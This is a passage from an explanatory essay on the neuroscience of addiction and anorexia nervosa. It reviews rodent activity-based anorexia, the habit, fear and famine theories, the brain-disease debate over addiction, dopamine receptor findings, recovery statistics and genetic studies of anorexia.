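| Surge that learning cannot cancel | Why a drug can come to outweigh larger rewards, and why use responds weakly to price | Blocking with cocaine, relapse after long abstinence, addiction without a drug |
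| Incentive sensitization | Craving set off by cues, use without enjoyment, late relapse | Use to relieve distress; its basis in dopamine is uncertain for heroin |
| Opposing reaction and shifted set level | Tolerance, withdrawal, use to feel normal | Relapse in people who feel well, addiction with little withdrawal |
| Habit | Use that continues when the outcome has lost its value, relapse without craving | Planning, craving and the effort to obtain a drug |
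| Variable reward and near misses | Persistence through losses, false beliefs about chance | Why most people who gamble can stop |

These accounts are more compatible than the disputes over them suggest. Sensitization and the shifted set level give different main reasons for drug use, but the same person could have both changes, with withdrawal strengthening the pull of a cue. In 2008 Redish and colleagues proposed that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, each a different way for normal decision-making to fail. One smoker may overvalue nicotine, another may smoke from habit, and a third may wrongly believe that smoking won't harm them. All three would receive the same diagnosis, but a treatment that helped the first might do nothing for the other two. A clinician would need tests designed to identify which failure a person has, because a record of how much the person uses would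 look much the same in every case.

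## How does anorexia arise in a brain that is built to seek food?

A person with an addiction pursues a reward to excess. Anorexia nervosa is harder to explain by the same principles, because the person resists a drive that should grow stronger as the illness gets worse. Under the steeper version of Keramati and Gutkin's rule, a meal earned a reward of 375 when the energy store was at 80 and 975 when it was at 60, further below the set level of 100. Suppose a girl on a diet gets a reward of 500 from refusing the meal, through praise or a feeling of control. She would refuse it at 80 but should eat it by the time her energy store falls to 60.

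Roughly speaking, most diets end when hunger outweighs the value of refusing food. An account of anorexia has to explain why this does not happen. The value of refusing food might grow along with hunger, hunger might lose its influence over behaviour, or the person might stop weighing hunger against the value of refusing food.

### How the body regulates hunger

Fat cells release leptin, which reduces appetite, and the empty stomach releases ghrelin, which increases it. Leptin inhibits the AgRP neurons, which promote eating, and excites the neighbouring POMC neurons, which reduce appetite. Ghrelin excites the AgRP neurons. As a person loses fat, leptin falls and appetite rises. Low leptin also slows the body's use of energy and can stop menstruation.

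*Neural circuits regulating activity-based anorexia* (Yoon and Dulawa, 2026) describes recordings from rodents in which AgRP neurons became more active during a fast and less active as soon as the animal detected food, long before digestion could replace any energy. As with learned food cues, the neurons were responding to the prospect of a meal.

Most of this system seems to work in people with anorexia. Their leptin is low and their ghrelin is usually high, as in anyone who is starving. Frank (2021), in *From Desire to Dread*, concludes from earlier studies that the hormonal response to weight loss is generally intact and that patients somehow override it. But in one experiment he reviews, the hypothalamus responded less in patients than in healthy people when researchers delivered sugar solution straight to the stomach through a tube. The patients were underweight at the time, so starvation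 may have caused the difference.

### Rats that run instead of eating

In 1967 Aryeh Routtenberg and A. W. Kuznesof reported that they could make healthy rats starve themselves. They fed the rats for one hour a day and gave them a running wheel for the rest of the time. The rats ran more and more, ate less than rats on the same schedule without a wheel, and in many cases lost weight until they died. Researchers now call this activity-based anorexia.

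The usual experiment has four groups. *Dysregulation of Hippocampal Autophagic Machinery in the Activity‐Based Anorexia Rat Model* (2026), for example, used ten adolescent female rats per group and let the restricted groups eat as much as they liked for two hours a day. The general pattern in such experiments is as follows.

| | Food always available | Food for a short period each day |
|---|---|---|
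| No wheel | The animal keeps a healthy weight | The animal adapts and survives |
| Wheel | The animal keeps a healthy weight | Running rises, eating falls and weight keeps dropping |

The experimenters locked the wheels during those two hours, so the rats could not skip meals to run, but those with both a wheel and limited food still reached the study's threshold for anorexia within four days. Researchers no longer let the animals die. In the protocol of *Toward a Genetic Signature of Resistance to Activity‐Based Anorexia* (2025), rats had 90 minutes of food a day for at most ten days, and were removed early if they lost more than a fifth of their starting weight. Some rats were resistant and never lost that much.

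Mice, hamsters, gerbils, guinea pigs and chipmunks also develop the condition, which is good evidence that a fatal pattern of behaviour does not require a rare defect. Two circumstances that a normal animal can survive separately become dangerous together, and studying its response to each one alone would not have revealed the danger.

The most common explanation for why starving animals run is that they are searching for food. In the wild, a hungry animal that moves may find something to eat, but on a wheel it can keep running without finding anything. A 2025 experiment reviewed by Yoon and Dulawa supports this idea. Researchers marked the neurons that were active in part of the hypothalamus while mice had activity-based anorexia. When they reactivated those neurons later, with plenty of food available, the mice both ate more and ran more. Hunger therefore seems able to drive both behaviours,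 and the surroundings affect which one the animal does.

It is also unclear why the animals eat so little when food arrives. Sutton Hickey and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in mice that had already lost weight, using engineered receptors that let an otherwise inactive drug switch chosen neurons on or off. The mice ate more, ran less and began to recover, which would suggest that the hunger signal had been too weak. But when Miletta and colleagues activated the same neurons by another method, the mice ran for longer, with no change in how much they ate or how long they survived.

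Results on dopamine are just as hard to reduce to a single excess or shortage. When Foldi and colleagues activated the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens in rats, the animals ate more and did not develop the condition. *A pontomesencephalic-mesolimbic circuit modulates activity-based anorexia* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result in mice. Activating brainstem neurons that indirectly quiet midbrain dopamine cells made the condition worse when done over a long period, and suppressing these neurons eased it. Yet when another team silenced the dopamine neurons that connect to a serotonin-producing region, mice survived longer. In male mice, a shift in the balance between two types of cell in the nucleus accumbens increased running and weight loss without changing how much the animals ate.

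Schnapp and colleagues destroyed a class of neurons in and near the amygdala that suppress feeding and respond to stress. When food was always available, this did not change how much the animals ate or ran, but under the anorexia conditions it prevented the weight loss, the drop in eating and the increase in running. The animals are therefore probably reacting partly to a threat, as well as looking for food.

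The model has a serious weakness as an account of the human disorder. The experimenter limits the rat's food, whereas a person with anorexia refuses food that is available. Rats also recover when the restriction ends. In the 2025 protocol, all the animals returned to their starting weight once they could eat freely. A high-fat diet largely prevents or reverses the condition in rats, but patients particularly avoid high-fat food. Rats don't fear gaining weight or misjudge the size of their bodies. The experiments can help explain how weight loss and restlessness reinforce each other, but not why a person starts eating less.

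### Dieting that becomes a habit

Timothy Walsh, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, argued in 2013 that anorexia persists because dieting becomes a habit. Steinglass and Walsh (2016) describe the steps in *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa*. A young person starts dieting on purpose and finds it rewarding, perhaps because it brings compliments, a sense of achievement or self-control, or relief from anxiety. The person repeats the behaviour at every meal, until the start of a meal alone triggers a fixed routine. Once an action is a habit, it no longer depends on what it achieves, which would explain why growing hunger doesn't stop the dieting.

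The early rewards are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from what patients remember after becoming ill. Patients need not have been unusually sensitive to approval, since ordinary pleasure in a compliment might be enough. *Neurobiology of social reward valuation in adults* (Sweitzer, Watson and colleagues, 2018) found no difference in brain response to smiling faces between 20 women who had regained weight after anorexia and 24 healthy women. But strangers' smiles are a poor test of how someone responds to a friend's praise, and the study could not show how the women with a history of anorexia had reacted before they fell ill.

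Karin Foerde and colleagues published the main imaging test of the habit theory in 2015. They studied 21 women with anorexia and 21 healthy people, according to Columbia University's *New Study Reveals Key Differences in Brain Activity*. Each participant rated foods for taste and healthiness, then lay in a brain scanner and chose between one food they had rated as neutral and each of 75 others, knowing they would receive one of their choices as a snack. The patients chose high-fat foods far less often than the healthy participants. The choices also predicted how much people ate at a laboratory meal the next day (correlation 0.61), so the task reflected real eating to some extent.

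Activity in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, rose and fell with choices in the patients but not in the healthy group. The dorsal striatum takes part in habits, so Steinglass and Walsh regard the result as support for their theory, though they say it was not a definitive test. But parts of the same region also support goal-directed action, and the patients' behavior looks more like following a goal than acting automatically. They tended to rate unhealthy foods as less tasty, and when a food did seem tasty but unhealthy, they were more likely than the healthy group to turn it down.

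In *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making following treatment* (Foerde, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), the team then tested whether the difference disappeared with treatment. They scanned 24 women on admission to hospital and again after they had regained weight, along with 29 healthy women. On admission, the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, had an average link to food choice of 0.70 in the patients and 0.15 in the healthy women, on the study's scale. After treatment the figures were 0.37 and 0.18, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But on average the patients chose high-fat foods no more often than before.

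If activity in the caudate caused the restriction, a fall in that activity should have changed what the women chose. The patients whose caudate activity fell most did tend to choose more high-fat foods, but the correlation was −0.43, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. The original finding also needs more independent checks. According to the systematic review *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (2024), most of the eight studies that had used this kind of task with acutely ill patients came from one research group.

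Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026), in *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, asked whether patients decide differently or just start from different preferences. They gave 30 patients and 29 healthy women 210 choices between pairs of foods that each woman had already rated. The patients preferred low-fat foods, but once the researchers accounted for the ratings, the two groups decided in much the same way. Both chose faster the more they preferred one food to the other. A purely automatic response to food should not depend on how the two foods compare.

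When food choices took longer, activity increased in patients' striatum and hippocampus, a region important for memory, but mainly in the hippocampus in healthy women. Muratore and colleagues suggest that patients draw on different sources of information when they judge a food. The researchers had planned to test 45 people in each group, but the pandemic prevented it. The evidence was only about two to one in favour of both groups deciding alike, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

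Other researchers have tested whether people with anorexia are generally more prone to habits. Foerde (2025), in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*, reviewed devaluation tests with patients. Most found no difference from healthy people, though one found stronger habits in patients who only restrict food. Results from a task that measures planning are more favourable to the theory. In one study, patients planned less than healthy people whether the reward was money or food, both before and after they regained weight. Their habitual learning was no stronger, so any shift towards habit came from weaker planning.

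Since anorexia involves avoidance, avoidance habits may be a better test. Hennig, Boehm and colleagues (2025), in *Avoidance habit learning in adolescents and young women with anorexia nervosa*, trained 45 patients and 45 healthy participants over 392 trials to press the correct buttons to avoid losing points. They then removed the penalty and changed the task to see how often the old responses intruded. The patients' habits were no stronger than the healthy participants', and the patients performed better overall. Breier, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Avoidance habit learning after recovery from anorexia nervosa*, likewise found no difference in 40 people who had recovered.

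Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that an hour of pressing buttons is weak evidence about a routine that a person has followed at every meal for years. Patients do describe their own eating as strongly habitual, and Foerde notes that these habits are stronger in those who have been ill longer. A small trial described in *Psychological Treatments for People With Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (2020) randomly assigned 22 hospital patients to a therapy aimed at breaking habits or to supportive therapy. The habit therapy weakened patients' routines more than supportive therapy did. But it also taught them to manage their emotions, so the benefit may not have come from changing habits.

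In *The Effects of Acute Dopamine Precursor Depletion*, O'Hara, Keyes and colleagues (2016) temporarily lowered dopamine in 17 women who had recovered from anorexia and 15 healthy women, using a drink that lacked the building blocks of dopamine. The women could then press keys to earn time on an exercise game, with each reward requiring more presses than the last. The healthy women worked less than they did after a normal drink, but the recovered women worked just as hard after either one. O'Hara and colleagues interpret the recovered women's persistence as a drive that began with reward and has since become habitual, but a strong conscious wish to exercise could have had the same effect.

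It is hard to design a test that decides whether refusing food is a habit or goal-directed. A patient who says she wants to recover may still be terrified of gaining weight. If so, avoiding weight gain has kept its value for her, and her refusal may still be goal-directed. So although she seems to act by habit against her own wishes, her refusal can't serve as a devaluation test.

### When food becomes frightening

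Guido Frank, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Diego, thinks fear is central to anorexia. He proposes that people with anorexia have learned to treat food as a threat, and that signals from the striatum then override hunger in the hypothalamus. He draws on animal experiments by Berridge and colleagues, who found that chemical changes near the front of the nucleus accumbens make a rat eat, while similar changes near the back of this region make it behave as if it were in danger. The response also depends on how safe the surroundings seem.

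This kind of fear can sustain itself through ordinary learning. Suppose a girl expects eating a certain food to make her feel very bad (a value of −10), when it would be only mildly unpleasant (−2). If she ate it, the prediction error would be +8. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation would rise to −6, and then to −4 the next time she ate it. If she refuses the food, there is no such error to learn from, so her expectation stays at −10. Refusing also brings relief, which makes her more likely to refuse again. *Food Restriction in Anorexia Nervosa in the Light of Modern Learning Theory* (2023) similarly discusses restriction as learned avoidance.

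This explains why the fear lasts, but growing hunger would still overcome a fear that stayed constant. Frank proposes that starvation strengthens the fear. In rats, a week of food restriction makes drugs such as cocaine release more dopamine. *Activity‐based anorexia enhances glutamatergic synaptic transmission and neuronal excitability* (2026) reports that neurons in the nucleus accumbens of female mice become more excitable during activity-based anorexia. Such changes would normally help a hungry animal find food. Frank thinks that in someone who already fears food, they strengthen the urge to avoid it instead.

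His main human evidence comes from *Association of Brain Reward Learning Response With Harm Avoidance, Weight Gain* (Frank, DeGuzman and colleagues, 2018). The researchers scanned 56 girls and young women with anorexia and 52 healthy ones after breakfast. The participants learned that one picture predicted a taste of sugar solution and another predicted no taste. On a fifth of trials, the researchers swapped the outcomes to create prediction errors. In the patients, these errors produced a larger response in parts of the striatum and in the insula, a region involved in taste and bodily feelings.

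The difference was reliable but modest. After adjusting for medication, anxiety, depression and age, group membership explained about 12 percent of the remaining variation in the left caudate and less in the other regions. Patients with stronger responses in some frontal areas and the insula gained weight more slowly during treatment, but the researchers reported no such link for the striatum, where the groups had differed most. The two groups found the sugar about equally pleasant, so the patients had not simply stopped liking it.

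Frank and colleagues also estimated the direction of influence between brain regions when participants received sugar. Influence seemed to run from the hypothalamus to the striatum in healthy participants and in the opposite direction in patients. This fits the idea that fear overrides hunger, but they inferred the direction from patterns of activity in brain scans and did not directly compare the strength of the connections in the two groups.

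The analysis also measured how surprising an outcome was, not whether it was better or worse than expected. A larger response may therefore mean that patients react more to anything unexpected, which is plausible because half of them had an anxiety disorder. The scanner tracked blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so the evidence about dopamine is indirect. Frank acknowledges that few studies have measured dopamine directly in patients, and one that looked at its receptors found no difference from healthy people.

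Fear of food and weight gain is one of the main signs of anorexia, but it is unclear whether the brain response came before the illness or resulted from it. Scans taken at a single time cannot settle this. If Frank is right about the effects of starvation, we would expect a larger response after starvation whether or not it was there before.

### What starvation does by itself

In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys ran an experiment at the University of Minnesota to learn how to help people starving in the war. Thirty-six healthy men, all conscientious objectors, agreed to live on too little food for about six months. They became depressed, irritable and withdrawn, and lost interest in sex. They constantly thought and talked about food. Some collected recipes and cookbooks, and many made their meals last as long as possible or developed rituals around them.

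Much of this also occurs in anorexia, where patients often think about food all day, read recipes and cook for other people. The experiment suggests that starvation can cause such behaviour, along with some of the low mood and rigidity, in someone with no eating disorder. Preoccupation with food also suggests that a patient's hunger drive is still working. She may want food in Robinson and Berridge's sense, in that it holds her attention, while trying hard not to eat it.

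More recent studies also suggest that part of the disorder depends on the starved state. The caudate difference in Foerde's food-choice task faded as patients regained weight. Hennig and colleagues had seen better task performance and extra activity in control-related brain regions in underweight patients, but Breier and colleagues found neither in people who had recovered. If starvation also makes a person more rigid and anxious, she will find it harder to change how she eats, which prolongs the starvation.

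However, the Minnesota volunteers wanted to eat. They felt weak and moved as little as they could, and when the researchers increased their food, many ate enormous amounts and still felt hungry. The comparison is imperfect, because Keys chose adult men in good health and other people controlled their meals, whereas anorexia usually begins in adolescent girls. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that starvation alone causes anorexia, and it suggests that something else is already opposing hunger when the weight loss begins.

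Ending starvation also does not end the restriction. The women in the 2021 food-choice study had reached a normal weight and felt better, but their food choices had barely changed. If starvation were all that kept the disorder going, restoring their weight should have changed those choices more.

### A response to famine

Shan Guisinger, a clinical psychologist, argued in 2003 that anorexia is an evolved response to famine. When food ran out in one place, a group of foragers had to travel, and stopping to look for scraps could have killed them. Someone who lost interest in food, felt restless and energetic, and did not notice how thin they had become might have led the others to a place with more food. In Guisinger's view, losing weight by dieting today can trigger the same response in people who have inherited it.

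Some animals eat little even when food is within reach. Some birds lose weight while they sit on their eggs, and many animals eat little while they migrate or prepare to hibernate. Biologists explain several of these cases by a temporary fall in the weight the body defends. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, if the set level dropped from 100 to 60, an animal at 60 would have no shortage to correct, and a meal would become a punishment. This would explain refusing food more simply than habit or fear does. Activity-based anorexia adds some support, because so many species become restless when food is short, and Yoon and Dulawa accept that this restlessness could have helped animals migrate.

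But people with anorexia do not look like animals whose set level has fallen. Their hormones still indicate a severe shortage, and they usually remain preoccupied with food. The hypothesis also does not easily explain why they don't resume eating. An animal that fled a famine would need to start eating again when it found food, as rats do when the experiment ends, but people with anorexia are often surrounded by food throughout the illness.

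The Minnesota volunteers are another problem for Guisinger's hypothesis, since starvation made them tired and hungry. Guisinger can answer that only some people carry the trait, and anorexia does run in families. But the hypothesis is then hard to refute, because any starving person who behaves differently can be said to lack the trait. If she were right, the comparison with addiction would change considerably, because the refusal to eat would come from an innate response that modern conditions trigger by mistake, and learning would play a much smaller part.

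### From a first diet to a fixed pattern

An imaginary patient shows how these explanations might fit together and where the evidence is thin. Elena, who is 15, anxious and hard-working, starts a diet with two friends. Her friends give up within a month, but Elena continues. Steinglass and Walsh report that almost all adolescent girls say they have dieted, while anorexia affects about 1 percent of women, so dieting cannot be the whole cause. Some patients first lose weight for another reason, such as an illness or hard training in a sport.

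People compliment her, and keeping to her rules calms her at a time when much else feels out of control. Many patients describe something like this, and simple reward learning would lead her to repeat whatever came before the praise or the calm. This step is still weakly tested, because researchers rarely study people closely before they become ill. A patient looking back after several years may remember the rewards that best fit how she now understands herself.

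As Elena loses weight, her leptin falls. She thinks about food for much of the day, and becomes irritable and less flexible. The Minnesota experiment and the known effects of the hormones are good evidence for this stage. She also becomes restless, as many patients do, and rats with limited food behave similarly. But the volunteers in Minnesota slowed down, so starvation doesn't always make people restless.

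Eating more now frightens her. She avoids certain foods, feels relieved, and never finds out that eating them would have been bearable. Experiments on avoidance make it credible that fear persists this way. Frank's proposal that starvation has strengthened her brain's learning signals, and so deepened the fear, is more speculative. It would explain why hunger does not make her eat, but nobody has followed a group of people from before their first diet to see whether those signals change in the order he suggests.

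After two years, Elena follows the same routines at every meal and becomes distressed if anything interrupts them. She says she no longer knows why she follows them. Patients' reports suggest that such routines have become habits, but laboratory tests have produced mixed results. Some of her behaviour still takes planning, and she can explain in detail why she chose one food over another. Habit may therefore explain her mealtime routines without explaining why she fears changing them.

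In hospital Elena regains weight and her mood improves, but she still prefers the foods she chose when she was ill. Relapse is a well-established risk at this point. Up to half of adult patients return to hospital within a year of leaving, according to Steinglass and Walsh, whereas about three-quarters of adolescents who receive treatment are in partial or full remission after a year. We would expect this difference if years of repetition made the disorder harder to reverse. But many adults in treatment were severely ill from the start and never responded, so the difference does not prove that time entrenched the disorder.

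## Is the brain circuitry behind these disorders normal?

Elena's two friends started the same diet and gave it up within a month. Similarly, *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Volkow, Koob and McLellan, 2016) estimates that only about 10 percent of people exposed to addictive drugs develop the most severe form of addiction. If everyone has the same basic drives and learns by the same rules, something else must explain why only some people fall ill, and it might be a fault in their brains.

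Whether people with addiction or anorexia have normal brains depends on what "normal" means. It can mean that a brain has the design humans share, that it falls within the usual range of variation, or that it is undamaged. A mildly short-sighted eye has the human design and no injury, while an eye scarred by a chemical burn started with the same design but is now damaged. Similarly, a brain might be ordinary when a person first takes a drug and damaged ten years later.

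Ordinary rats give themselves drugs and starve on running wheels, so the brain design that mammals share seems to be enough for such behaviour to begin. Researchers mostly disagree about the role of individual variation and brain damage.

### The brain-disease view of addiction

In 1997 Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that addiction is a brain disease. He and others wanted to counter the belief that addiction is a failure of character, a belief that kept many people from getting treatment.

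Volkow and colleagues describe addiction as an acquired disease. In their account, repeated surges of dopamine change a brain that may have worked well before. The drug comes to release much less dopamine than it does in someone who has never used it. Everyday pleasures fade and stress circuits become overactive, as in Koob's theory of allostasis. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and restrain themselves, also works less well. Volkow and colleagues think this is why a person can sincerely resolve to stop and then fail.

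A weaker dopamine response is hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's sensitization theory, which predicts a stronger one. *The mesocorticolimbic system in stimulant use disorder* (London, Groman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of stronger responses. Repeated doses of amphetamine can increase dopamine release in volunteers, and among people who were not dependent, those who had used stimulants more had a larger response to cocaine. The response may grow during early use and shrink once a person is dependent, but comparing different groups can't establish that sequence.

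### Dopamine receptors

The best-known physical sign of addiction is a shortage of D2 receptors, proteins through which dopamine acts on neurons, in the striatum. PET scans can estimate how many are available, although the usual tracers also bind to the closely related D3 receptor. *Kappa-Opioid Receptor Signaling in the Striatum* lists six studies of cocaine users, all of which found about 15 to 20 percent less binding than in comparable people. For alcohol, *Alcohol and the Brain* cites a pooled analysis of 105 dependent people and 113 healthy ones that found an average difference of 0.78 standard deviations.

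Two groups that differ by this much still overlap considerably. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 22 percent of healthy people have fewer available receptors than the average dependent person. The shortage also seems to be absent from several addictions. *Psychedelic therapy in the treatment of addiction* reports that researchers found no significant difference in receptor availability between healthy people and people addicted to opiates, cannabis, tobacco or gambling. If the shortage is absent there, it can't be the common cause of addiction, even if it matters for alcohol and stimulants.

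It is also unclear whether the shortage comes before the drug use. *Multimodal neuroimaging of alcohol use* notes that its size may vary with how long a person has been abstinent, which suggests that drinking causes part of it. But male monkeys that had fewer available receptors before their first dose of cocaine later took more of it. Rats took less cocaine after researchers used a virus to increase the D2 receptors in their striatum. In *Repeated Cocaine Intake Differentially Impacts Striatal D2/3 Receptor Availability*, Urueña-Méndez, Dimiziani and colleagues (2023) found fewer available receptors in a line of rats that is unusually impulsive and drawn to novelty.

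In female monkeys the relation was reversed, and those with more receptors took more cocaine. Social rank may help explain this, since the vulnerable males were subordinate animals that had suffered repeated attacks, while the vulnerable females were dominant. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, cite evidence that changes in a monkey's rank can alter its receptor levels. A low receptor reading may therefore reflect a healthy brain's response to its surroundings.

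### How often people recover

Gene Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, thinks the disease view fits badly with how addiction usually ends. In *Addiction and Choice* (2013), he used a survey of more than 42,000 Americans to work out how long dependence lasts. Each year, roughly the same proportion of those still dependent recovered, no matter how long they had been dependent. He could therefore calculate a half-life for each drug, the time it takes for half the people dependent on it to stop using it at a harmful level. The last two columns below are calculated from the half-lives.

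| Drug | Half-life of dependence | Share recovering each year | Still dependent after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | 12.5% |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 11% | 25% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | 59% |

Only 16 percent of people who were dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups, so most people probably recover without professional help. Their stated reasons for quitting often include money, fear of the courts or the wish to be a better parent. Heyman argues that nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease or diabetes for reasons like these.

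He also argues that if drugs damaged the ability to stop, people who had been dependent for longer should have been less likely to recover, and they were not. But people also grow older over those years, and many take on jobs and children that give them new reasons to quit. These changes could cancel out a growing difficulty in stopping.

Heilig and colleagues reply that such surveys include many people who were never seriously addicted. They describe a study that assessed people twice, five years apart, for whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Everyone diagnosed the first time should have been diagnosed again the second time. Among people from treatment clinics, about 90 percent of the women and 95 percent of the men were, but in a community sample, only about 30 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men were. Some apparent recoveries must therefore be errors of diagnosis.

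The survey figures also leave out opioids. When researchers followed opioid users for 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30 percent of the survivors were stably abstinent. But even heroin addiction can end quickly. According to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, only 5 percent of the American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year at home.

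Much of the disagreement comes from studying different people. Until the mid-1970s, researchers mostly followed patients in prison hospitals and similar institutions, many of whom had long arrest records, little schooling and no spouse. Heyman points out that such people are the least likely to quit. Heilig and colleagues accept that most people with a drug problem don't keep relapsing for life, and they no longer treat chronic relapse as part of the definition. They now base their case on a minority with severe problems. Close to 10 percent of people with alcohol dependence did not recover during the same survey, a group equal to more than 1 percent of the American population.

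### Response to incentives

People with addictions also change their behaviour when the rewards change. Higgins and colleagues paid cocaine users to stay off the drug and taught them about its effects. These users stayed abstinent for significantly longer than people in a 12-step treatment, although it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the money rather than the teaching. Animals respond to alternatives too. In 1940 Spragg reported that chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine but preferred morphine during withdrawal. Ahmed's laboratory found that rats trained on cocaine preferred sweet water, and rats trained on heroin, methamphetamine or alcohol show the same preference. Heyman adds that rats were equally likely to switch from cocaine to sweet water however much cocaine they had taken before.

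How far this counts against the disease view depends on what the view claims. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* takes it to mean that people with addictions literally cannot help using drugs, and the evidence on incentives refutes that. Heilig and colleagues answer that they never meant this. They hold that a person can still choose well much of the time, but that harmful choices have become more likely. Small changes in the odds can have large effects over time. Someone with a 99 percent chance of resisting each day has less than a 3 percent chance of going a year without a lapse.

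The main question, which Heilig and colleagues raise in their article, is whether addiction results from healthy brains responding normally to circumstances or from a pathology that makes bad choices more likely. They also ask where healthy and unhealthy choices could come from, if not from the brain. But because healthy choices come from the brain too, the fact that unhealthy ones do cannot show that anything is wrong with it.

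Heyman thinks addiction can develop in a healthy brain, because ordinary rules of choice can lead to a bad result. Suppose an evening with a drug is always worth more than a sober one, but regular use lowers the value of every evening. Someone who picks the better option each evening will keep taking the drug, and may end up worse off than if they had stayed sober.

| | Sober evening | Evening with the drug |
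|---|---|---|
| Someone who never uses | 10 | 13 |
| Someone who uses every night | 3 | 6 |

In every row, the drug looks better tonight, but the regular user gets 6 a night and the abstainer gets 10. A person who compares single evenings will end up worse off than one who compares whole ways of living, even if neither has a brain injury. This shows that normal choice could produce addiction, but it doesn't explain why some people make the broader comparison and others don't.

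### Learning or damage

Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, accepts that addiction changes the brain but denies that the changes are a disease. Pursuing any goal often and eagerly alters the striatum, and the brain routinely prunes connections it seldom uses. Lewis compares addiction to falling in love, which also involves dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a narrow focus on one goal. Compulsive gambling and binge eating involve patterns of brain activity much like those of drug addiction, although no drug is present to injure the brain.

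His best physical evidence concerns grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. Long-term drug users have less of it in parts of the prefrontal cortex. Connolly and colleagues reported normal amounts in people who had been abstinent for six months to a year, and more than normal in some who had been abstinent for longer. But people who manage a year without drugs may have had more grey matter to begin with. Even a real recovery would not settle the dispute, because damage can heal, as it does in a broken bone.

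Heilig and colleagues concede that most brain-imaging findings are not specific to addiction and can't establish what caused what. They make an exception for advanced alcohol addiction, in which the toxic effects of alcohol destroy a great deal of grey matter. This damage takes a long time to develop, so it may help explain why a person cannot stop drinking but not why they started drinking heavily.

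The philosopher Levy (2013) takes a position between the two camps in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*. He allows that addiction may always involve some brain dysfunction, but he argues that the dysfunction impairs people only in certain surroundings. He would therefore call addiction a disease in many cases, but not a brain disease.

### Differences that come before addiction

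London and colleagues describe a study of people dependent on stimulants and their siblings who were not. Both groups had a larger amygdala and putamen (part of the striatum) than unrelated healthy people, and weaker wiring in part of the prefrontal cortex. Drug use can't have caused these features in the siblings, so they probably run in families. They are also not enough to cause addiction, since the siblings had them without being addicted.

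Other studies followed people over time. In one, researchers scanned occasional stimulant users during a gambling task. Those who later developed a problem had taken more risks after a win than those who didn't, and parts of their frontal cortex and striatum had responded less to the results of risky choices. Their earlier stimulant use might have affected the scans. London and colleagues also cite work in which children's brain responses during a test of self-restraint predicted their later substance use.

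These differences look like the extremes of ordinary traits such as impulsiveness. Heilig and colleagues describe susceptibility to addiction in the same way. Many genes each add a little to it, so it varies smoothly across the population, and people above some threshold become ill. The threshold depends on the environment. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve and 10 percent of people are above the threshold. If drugs become cheaper and the threshold falls by half a standard deviation, about 22 percent will be above it, though nobody's genes have changed. Heilig and colleagues regard people above the threshold as having a disease, as doctors do with high blood pressure, but their model doesn't require a distinct defect found only in people who are ill.

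### Genes and anorexia

Starvation does not change a person's DNA sequence, so genetic studies can identify a predisposition to anorexia that existed before the illness. *Genome-wide Association Study Identifies Eight Risk Loci* (Watson, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2019) compared common DNA variants in 16,992 people who had had anorexia and a comparison group of 55,525 others, and linked eight regions of DNA to the disorder. The strongest variant raised the odds by about 17 percent, which would take a risk of 1 percent to about 1.17 percent. Healthy people also carry these variants, and in four of the eight regions the riskier version makes up 41 to 56 percent of the copies in the comparison group.

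All the common variants together account for an estimated 11 to 17 percent of the differences in people's susceptibility. A score that added up each person's known variants explained only about 1.7 percent.

Watson and colleagues also calculated genetic correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how far the same variants affect two traits in the same direction.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with anorexia |
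|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.45 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.25 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.25 |
| Physical activity | 0.17 |
| Type 2 diabetes | −0.22 |
| Leptin | −0.26 |
| Insulin resistance | −0.29 |
| Body mass index | −0.32 |

The correlations with psychiatric conditions are unsurprising, because many patients also have those conditions. Watson and colleagues took the negative correlations with weight and metabolism to suggest that anorexia is partly a metabolic disorder, and that patients may struggle to keep weight on for reasons besides the wish to be thin. If so, the hunger system may work somewhat differently from the start in people at risk, which would weaken the claim that the drives behind anorexia are ordinary.

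A larger study weakens the evidence for the metabolic part. *Genomic meta-analyses of binge-eating behavior and anorexia nervosa* (Termorshuizen, 2026) included 24,223 people with anorexia and again found eight genetic regions, six of them already known. Two of the regions from 2019 fell just short of the significance threshold. Only about 10 percent of the genetic variation behind anorexia was shared with body mass index. Removing that part left the correlations with psychiatric disorders steady or slightly higher, but weakened most of those with body size and metabolism. In the 2019 study, a similar correction had made little difference to the metabolic correlations. The 2026 study also found no significant genetic correlation between anorexia and lifelong thinness, so anorexia is probably not just an extreme form of natural thinness.

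If the risk of anorexia varied smoothly across the population, like the risk of addiction, we would expect many common genetic variants with small effects, as are found. But twin studies attribute far more of the risk to genes than the common variants account for. Rare variants with larger effects could explain part of the difference, and in some patients such a variant might be a real defect.

### Trait or consequence

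Genetic findings don't identify which circuits differ. Brain scans could, but most patients are underweight when scanned, and starvation affects the brain. *Could Dopamine Agonists Aid in Drug Development for Anorexia Nervosa?* (Frank, 2014) describes a study in which ill patients had about 30 percent less of dopamine's main breakdown product in their spinal fluid. The lower level could be a trait that made them vulnerable or a result of eating too little.

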